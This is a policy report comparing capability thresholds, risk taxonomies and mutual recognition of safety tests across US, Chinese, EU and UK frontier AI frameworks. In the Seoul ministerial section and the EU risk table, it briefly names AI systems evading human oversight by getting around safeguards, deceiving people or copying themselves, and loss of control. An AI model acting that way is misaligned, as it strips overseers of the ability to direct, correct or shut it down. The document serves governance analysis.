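# Harmonizing capability thresholds and risk taxonomies in US, Chinese, EU and UK frontier AI frameworks

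## Thresholds, risk taxonomies and recognition: the basic ideas

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Some of their abilities, such as finding flaws in software or advising on laboratory work with viruses, can help people do serious harm, so developers and governments test for them. In the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, governments and developers have also written down how capable a model can be in these areas before it should not be released without safeguards. Their documents differ in the harms they cover, how they measure a model and what they require when the result is high.

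The differences become a practical problem once a developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities and several governments must decide whether to accept the results. Each government can rely on the results, ask for more, or run its own tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, points out that evaluators who sort risks differently or set different tasks may reach different conclusions about the same model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will resist giving each testing body its own form of access or waiting through repeated evaluations that produce the same evidence.

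Governments also compete over who tests new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal settled the question of access but left open what either government should do with the other's findings. AISI's American counterpart is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of its published tests carry its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

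### How a threshold works

A threshold ties a measurement to a decision made in advance. The drafters of a framework first name a hazard, for example that a person without scientific training could produce a dangerous virus. They then choose an ability that would contribute to it, such as correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure, and set a level of that ability. If evaluators find that the model reaches this level, the framework calls for further assessment, stronger safeguards, a report to an authority or a halt. Setting the level early makes it harder for a developer with a finished product to persuade itself that the risk is acceptable.

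A risk taxonomy is the list of hazards a framework covers, and a test result can count under that framework only if it fits the list. The World Internet Conference report sorts risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. CAISI's mandate, as NIST describes it, concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A finding about a model's effect on employment or education fits the conference's list but has no obvious place in CAISI's. A finding about biological weapons is relevant to both, though the conference's list could class it as either misuse or catastrophic risk, where the report also places the spread of dangerous capabilities.

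Many frameworks describe thresholds in words instead of numbers, so readers can disagree about whether a model has reached them. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a phrase from an early OpenAI framework. Under British government guidance from 2023, several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts the same standard for evaluators with access to the same resources.

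### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which rules apply to a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. Developers can forecast and count computation before they have a finished model to test, but it is a limited guide to what the model can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation and that a large model may be harmless. The Forum recommends using compute thresholds at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

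A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model calls for further assessment, safeguards or a halt. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm, in likelihood and severity, above which a government or company does not accept the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Other industries set specific numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per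 plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million, and risks in between require judgment.

Risk thresholds are the most principled of these instruments, because governments ultimately care about harm, but they are also the hardest to apply. Aviation regulators have long records of failures to draw on, whereas AI has little such history, and an estimate of its risk depends on how many people will attempt an attack, how good the defences are and what the model adds. Capabilities can be tested, so most company frameworks use them as a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend keeping the two connected by deciding how much risk is acceptable, modelling the path from capability to harm, and setting the capability threshold at the point where the modelled risk would exceed the limit.

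Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, each success costs $5 million, and a government will tolerate $20 million a year in added losses. That limit allows four extra successes, or a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the success rate, so the capability threshold belongs at the test score where evaluators expect a rise of that size. A second government with the same limit but an estimate of 2,000 attempts would have to set its threshold where evaluators expect a rise of 0.2 points. Governments that agree on acceptable risk may therefore still set different capability thresholds. Two governments can also share a capability threshold for quite different reasons, without agreeing on acceptable risk.

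The proxy has its own weakness, because an ability measured in a laboratory does not account for who will have access to the model or what they will connect it to. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) polled 166 experts, who generally favoured using several types of threshold for different purposes. They widely agreed that training computation alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, but were split over what other role it should have. Some respondents also questioned whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, although the survey did not ask about this.

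### Uplift, baseline and elicitation

Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with a stated alternative, called the baseline. In another invented example, 10 of 100 novices complete a planning task with internet search, and 25 of another 100 complete it with the new model, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. If the comparison group had used last year's AI models instead and 22 had succeeded, the uplift would be only 3 points, even though the new model is the same. Chance alone could easily produce a 3-point gap in groups of this size.

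Measuring a new model against internet search counts help that people could already get from an older model. Measuring against existing models avoids this, but the baseline then rises with every release, so a series of models that each add 3 points would never cross a 10-point threshold, however large their combined increase. The choice of baseline matters even more for what the Frontier Model Forum calls outcome-based thresholds, where assessors ask whether a model could uniquely enable a threat scenario, because they can't answer that without specifying the alternatives.

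Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100 people in each group, the 15-point estimate is compatible with a true uplift of about 5 to 25 points, so a government with a limit of 10 could not be sure whether the model exceeded it. In the US, NIST's CAISI, under its new name, has issued draft guidance on how to run and report such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST will accept comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

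Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking task in one attempt may solve it when it can run code and try fifty times. A high score is good evidence that the ability exists, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. A government reading someone else's low score therefore needs to know how hard the evaluators tried. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* stated that consistent ways of making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge.

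### Safeguards and residual risk

Safeguards are measures that help prevent a model's abilities from being used for harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering dangerous answers, limiting who gets access and protecting the model from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied them. The World Internet Conference report asks evaluators to distinguish a model's inherent harmful capabilities from its residual risk, which matters when reading a foreign test report. Testing the model without its refusals measures what a thief or a determined user might obtain, while testing the finished product measures what an ordinary customer can obtain. The same model can do badly on one test and well on the other, and both reports would be accurate.

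For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the two figures are closer because users can remove many of the safeguards. A government that accepts a test of the protected product as evidence about the downloadable version would be relying on a test that measures something else.

### Four degrees of agreement

Two governments can agree about safety tests to different degrees, which the table orders by how much each side hands over.

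| Degree | What the two sides share | What each still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | Terms and a list of risks | How to test, whose results to trust, where the threshold lies |
| Same tests | Tasks, elicitation and scoring | Whose results to trust, where the threshold lies |
| Acceptance of test data | Measurements that one side made | Where the threshold lies and what follows from crossing it |
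| Acceptance of the verdict | The conclusion that a model is or is not acceptable | Little, apart from the right to withdraw |

People can use the same term without realizing they mean different things by it. Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean an ability together with the mitigations it calls for, while others mean only the ability. "Red line" has no universally accepted definition either. In their survey, it meant an ability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. A negotiator who assumes that meaning could misread a text in which safeguards can bring a model back within the limits.

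Shared tests remove some of the ambiguity. Without them, safety evidence is hard for outsiders to verify or reproduce, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes, and regulators in different jurisdictions demand different kinds and strengths of evidence. Accepting data also requires confidence in the people who ran the test. Few countries have set up arrangements for this. The World Internet Conference report examined public information on 24 countries and found that 14 had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation protocols, but fewer than 30% had them for mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement.

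Governments do not have to move through the table's rows in order. In ordinary product trade, a laboratory in the exporting country can test goods against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the certificate even though the two countries' rules still differ. Similarly, AISI could run a test to an American protocol, and CAISI could accept the data without Britain adopting the protocol.

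### Harmonization, equivalence and mutual recognition

In trade law, harmonization means making the definitions or rules of different jurisdictions the same or compatible. Under equivalence recognition, the rules stay different, but one jurisdiction decides that the other's achieve the same result as its own. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), written on behalf of consumer groups, explains that in a mutual recognition agreement each side accepts the other's test results or certificates, and that the agreement can rest on harmonized rules, equivalence or an outside standard. APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, sees the main benefit of such agreements as reducing duplicated work without requiring common rules or processes.

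A country can recognize another's rules as equivalent at its own discretion, case by case and without the other country doing the same. If the two rules do not achieve the same result, however, companies can enter the stricter market by meeting only the weaker rule, a risk that full harmonization avoids.

*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) distinguishes two very different kinds of mutual recognition. Under the more far-reaching kind, recognition of rules, goods that are lawful in one country may enter the other. The paper found only two cases of this, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, both of which rest on unusually deep economic integration. Under recognition of conformity assessment, the importing country only trusts foreign bodies to test goods against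 its own requirements, and it gives up none of its safety objectives.

So a government can accept a test result without accepting the policy consequence that another government attaches to it. If one country requires new safeguards at an uplift of 10 points and another at 20, both can accept the earlier figure of 15. The first would order safeguards and the second would allow the release, and neither would have to repeat the study. But the second country could not use the figure, even if correct, if its rule measured uplift over existing models, because the study measured uplift over internet search.

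The central question about recognition between the United States, China, the EU and the UK is whether governments must agree on definitions before they can accept each other's safety tests. One possible answer is that they should agree on definitions first. Pistillo, for example, wants standards bodies to draw up a common taxonomy of the component abilities that lead to dangerous ones, which company frameworks could then refer to. Another is that they should start with testing and let common definitions develop from shared practice. The World Internet Conference report proposes starting with joint evaluations and gradually exploring mutual recognition of results, and the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise describes best practice that could later inform formal standards. A third is that governments can do without common definitions.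 Each would keep its own terms and thresholds, and recognize another's system where it judges that the two systems give the same protection.

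## The Seoul commitments and the United Kingdom: thresholds set by developers

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. An update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025 added more companies, bringing the total to 20. Each company promised to write and publish its own definition of what makes a model too dangerous, so the commitments contain no common definition. They are voluntary, and the United Kingdom relies on them because it has no threshold in law.

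### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. The company should also consider outside evaluations as appropriate, including any by its home government.

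Paragraph II deals with thresholds. Under paragraph III, each company explains how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under paragraph IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company continues developing or deploying it only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, it does not develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph V commits companies to keep improving their methods.

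The last three paragraphs concern accountability. Under paragraph VI, companies assign roles and resources for carrying out the first five. Under paragraph VII, they report publicly on their progress, but may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks. According to a UK government press release, companies would publish their frameworks before the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025.

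Under Paragraph II, a company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close the model is to a breach. It defines the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including, as appropriate, the government of the country where it is headquartered. The thresholds should align with international agreements that this government has joined. The company should also explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end of the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

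Because the Seoul thresholds take mitigations into account, a model can have a very dangerous capability and still comply if its safeguards are good enough. A Seoul threshold is therefore weaker than a red line, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations.

### What paragraph II leaves open

Paragraph II lacks most of the details a tester would need to apply it. The text does not list the severe risks, so one company can cover biological weapons and cyberattacks while another adds political manipulation. It also sets no common unit for thresholds. Companies may base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, so one threshold could be a test score and another a number of deaths. The text does not set a baseline for uplift or specify the test, the elicitation effort or who runs the test.

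Even the requirement that a breach be assessable is loose, because the note does not specify who should be able to assess it. A threshold that only the company's own staff can apply would arguably satisfy the Seoul commitments but not the British guidance of 2023, under which several observers should agree.

The role of home governments creates a different problem for recognition. OpenAI takes input from the US government and Zhipu from the Chinese government, but the commitments do not require the two governments to compare their advice. If each company follows the commitments faithfully, its thresholds could drift towards its own government's priorities.

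*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identified the central gap: the commitments do not settle where the thresholds lie or whether the mitigations are sufficient. The author considered both crucial but hard to write into a commitment, and regretted that the text did not cover models that companies use internally. Still, the post called the promise more real than almost any alternative short of a commitment to a specific policy. The loose wording has some justification, since the signatories cited the evolving state of the science and a text with fixed tests might well have attracted fewer of them.

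### The ministers' statement

The next day, governments took on part of the missing work of defining thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2024). The Chinese government, from which Zhipu had promised to take input, therefore had no part in the parallel effort to define thresholds.

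The ministers named two severe risks. One is that a model could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. The other is that a model could evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval.

This is more specific than anything in the companies' text, since it names both a harm and, for weapons, the people who might cause it. But it gives no number or baseline for "meaningfully". The second risk also covers a model's propensity, or what it tends to do, which a test of ability alone cannot measure. Cyberattacks are not named as a severe risk, although most company policies now cover them.

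Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They aimed to develop proposals "for consideration" before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

No joint proposal appears to have followed. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no thresholds, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. The participating governments did not jointly explain what had happened to the plan, so the reasons are partly inferred. At Seoul they had stated only an ambition to develop proposals, without naming a drafting body or a method for choosing between rival definitions. Political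 priorities had also changed, as the French hosts widened the agenda to investment and public-interest uses of AI, and the US administration that took office in January 2025 put opportunity ahead of safety.

Each company, by contrast, had to produce a document under its own name, and outsiders could list those that missed the deadline. It was also clearer who was responsible for the more modest part of the ministers' plan, in which safety institutes would share methods and datasets. AISI has since run joint tests with its counterparts.

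### What developers published

Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organization that tests frontier models. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, as reported in MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

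Six of the other eight signatories had published no qualifying policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of these policies, puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

METR checked which components each of the twelve policies contained. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven had a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in tests. The three policies without capability thresholds were those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.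 Paragraph II also allows other kinds of threshold, so these companies are not necessarily in breach of it, but their policies name no capability for a foreign evaluator to test.

The companies' risk taxonomies overlapped but differed. The most common risks were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so evidence that a model could automate AI research would have counted under Anthropic's policy but not under Meta's. Google DeepMind's framework also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere concentrated on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

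Even when companies covered the same hazard, they described it differently. The table lists five thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (some also cover radiological and nuclear weapons), taken from the wording METR quotes.

| Developer and level | Who receives help | What the help leads to | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Creating or obtaining weapons and deploying them | None in the quoted wording |
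| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Meta, critical | Low- and moderate-skill actors, in its first scenario | Spread of known medium-impact weapons | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the scenario |
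| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people with medium skills | A novel threat for experts, a known one for the others | None in the quoted wording |

Suppose a study finds that novices do far better with a new model than with the tools of 2021, but that a rival's model already on sale helps them just as much. The new model's help counts in full under OpenAI's definition, because the baseline stays fixed in 2021. It also counts under Google DeepMind's, which excludes all generative AI from the comparison. Meta could conclude that the new model does not reach its critical level, because the model does not uniquely enable anything. Three American companies could therefore disagree about the same data while all complying with the Seoul commitments.

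Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had updated their frameworks by mid-2026, in some cases weakening their promises to pause. A crosswalk between company thresholds therefore needs a date and version number for every entry.

### How the frameworks scored

Researchers at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI risk management, graded the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They drew 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them among four equally weighted parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each company received a score on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. One researcher first scored three of the parts and another scored governance, then two more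 reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the highest-scoring practices from the existing frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Copying would help least with thresholds, which fall under risk analysis and evaluation. The combined best score in that category was 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Companies can borrow committees and audits from older industries, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still need to be developed.

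The detailed scores show that the companies had made little of paragraph II measurable. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none expressed that limit as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figure for misuse was more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The two financial figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred. Neither company gave the probability at which the risk would become unacceptable, so nobody can work back from acceptable harm to the test score at which to set a capability threshold.

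Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, usually because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. A numerical threshold is possible in at least one area, AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's threshold includes a generational advance in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

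Almost no company documented outside guidance on how much risk to accept. This casts doubt on whether companies kept their promise to take input from their home governments, but it does not show that they broke it, because Stelling and colleagues read only the published frameworks and officials may have advised companies in private. Undisclosed advice would still give another government little help in judging a threshold.

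Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, without judging its quality, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold set far too high. They also describe their standard as aspirational. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risk. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% from Stelling and colleagues. The ranking is thus less informative than the gaps that nearly all the companies share.

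xAI's case shows what can happen when a developer controls its own threshold. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results in cyber evaluations exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable revision from a retreat.

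### Zhipu and the missing Chinese framework

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit itself. Two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. Zhipu would be the natural place to look for a Chinese threshold written under the same commitments as the American ones.

The Chinese company Z.ai had not published a safety framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine companies by an American non-profit, lists Z.ai as a signatory without a published framework. In the institute's survey, the company itself answered that it had not yet published an official one. Mistral, the best-known European signatory, had not published a framework either.

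Z.ai also told the institute that it had a formal emergency plan and a 24-hour channel to government agencies for specific kinds of risk. It reported an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, which it said it had not published because the field was changing so quickly. These measures might matter a great deal in a crisis, but a foreign government cannot learn from them what level of capability Z.ai considers intolerable.

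In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the open release of the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it presented as strong in cyber defence, and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

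The delay is evidence that Z.ai makes the kind of judgment paragraph II describes. But Z.ai has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which result caused the delay or what would justify ending it. An American or British evaluator could test GLM-5.3 and send Z.ai the result, but neither side could look up what the company had promised to do in response.

### The British position

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new British government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Parliament has not since passed an Act setting a capability or compute threshold. A developer that crosses its own Seoul threshold therefore breaks a promise that no British statute makes legally binding. AISI is a research body without a regulator's powers. Companies give it access by agreement, and it cannot forbid a release.

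Developers also do not always commit to notifying the authorities. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind replied that it aimed to share relevant information with appropriate authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both answers leave the decision to inform a government largely to the company.

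Britain's contribution is measurement. In December 2025, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as AISI's first public overview.

In biology and chemistry, AISI found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Its internal studies showed that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported. Models were becoming more useful for designing plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, and might cut the work from weeks to days.

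Between 2023 and 2025, models progressed from cybersecurity tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience to tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. To measure autonomy, AISI tested models on software tasks that take a person about an hour. Models completed more than 40% of them, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, although AISI considered it unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. The estimates come from a narrow set of tasks, so they do not measure success against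 a defended company network.

The difference between the two rates matters to anyone setting a threshold. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at tasks eight times as long as those its best model can now complete. Reaching it would take three doublings, or two years at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one. If the developer needs 18 months to build the required safeguards, it has enough time only at the slower rate.

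AISI's measurements do not translate directly into the companies' thresholds. AISI compares models with human experts or reports the length of the tasks they can complete, while OpenAI's biological threshold concerns how much a model helps novices beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. To apply AISI's results to that threshold, an evaluator would have to show that a model that beats experts at troubleshooting also gives a novice enough extra help to create a known threat. The novice studies come closer. They show that novices can succeed, but do not establish how many more succeed than would have with the tools of 2021. Even with that figure, someone would still have to decide how much help is "meaningful".

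Because Britain has no legal test for frontier models to meet, it can easily exchange data with other governments but would struggle to exchange verdicts. AISI could accept an American measurement without checking whether it met such a test, but in return it could offer no statutory finding that a model is acceptable. A foreign government that wanted a British verdict would have to rely on the developer's own judgment and whatever AISI had measured.

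## The European Union: risk tiers backed by law

In the European Union, developers also write their own thresholds, but the law backs them. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

### From the Act to the code

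The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if it meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but the developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

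Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their obligations under the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Other companies can show compliance by other means.

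The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, add criteria based on capability or make the presumption easier to contest.

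### Four named risks and a duty to look for others

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, define as follows:

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the impact they could achieve |
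| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

Anyone comparing these risks with another country's list should use the chapter itself, because news reports can omit some of them. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report on a Commission announcement, lists cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights, but not weapons.

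Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power and non-human welfare. Each company then keeps the risks that meet the Act's definition, so two companies can have different lists beyond the four risks they share.

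When compiling the list, signatories take into account information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and from initiatives the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The chapter gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example. With that endorsement, a foreign institute's warning could enter a European risk assessment without a recognition agreement.

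### How Commitment 4 draws a line

Commitment 4 deals with whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the developer defines systemic risk tiers by what a model can do. The developer may also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. For other risks, a developer can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

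The developer then explains and justifies how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Its framework describes the safeguards each tier would require. A model that reaches a tier can still be released, depending on the residual risk.

The company must also add a safety margin to allow for the model improving after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and users getting around the safeguards. If the risks are still acceptable with this margin, the company may proceed. If they are unacceptable or soon will be, it must first make them acceptable by adding safeguards and repeating the assessment and, where necessary, by withholding, restricting or recalling the model.

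All of this governs how a developer draws the line and leaves its position to the developer:

| Element | Fixed by the chapter | Chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four specified risks and a search for others | Which other risks qualify |
| Unit | Measurable model capabilities | Which capabilities and which tests |
| Level | At least one tier the model has not reached | Where every tier lies |
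| Baseline for uplift | None | Any baseline, or none |
| Elicitation | At least state of the art, and equal to what relevant attackers could manage | Particular tools, prompts and computing budget |
| Safety margin | The uncertainties it must allow for | Its size |
| Decision | No proceeding while risk is unacceptable | How much risk is acceptable |

Suppose two companies test their models on hacking tasks, and both models complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 8 hours. Both companies add a 50% margin and treat the result as 12 hours. The first set its next tier at 10 hours, so it must apply stronger safeguards. The second set its next tier at 40 hours, so it can release the model with its existing safeguards. Both have followed the procedure, provided each can justify its tier.

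The AI Office could still challenge the second company, because tiers must be "appropriate", which the chapter's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. But officials would have to argue from the facts of the case that 40 hours is too high, since the chapter gives no figure for comparison.

The Office can base its arguments on far more information than the public has under the Seoul commitments. It receives each company's unredacted framework, and every update comes with a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. It also receives a report on each model, normally by the time of release, with the evaluation results that matter for systemic risk, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report must compare the inherent risk of the fully elicited model with the residual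 risk once safeguards are in place. Outsiders may see much less, because companies publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### External evaluators and tests done abroad

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A signatory is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

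An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security. It must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and the developer must not control its conclusions. The chapter does not require the evaluator to be European or to hold EU accreditation.

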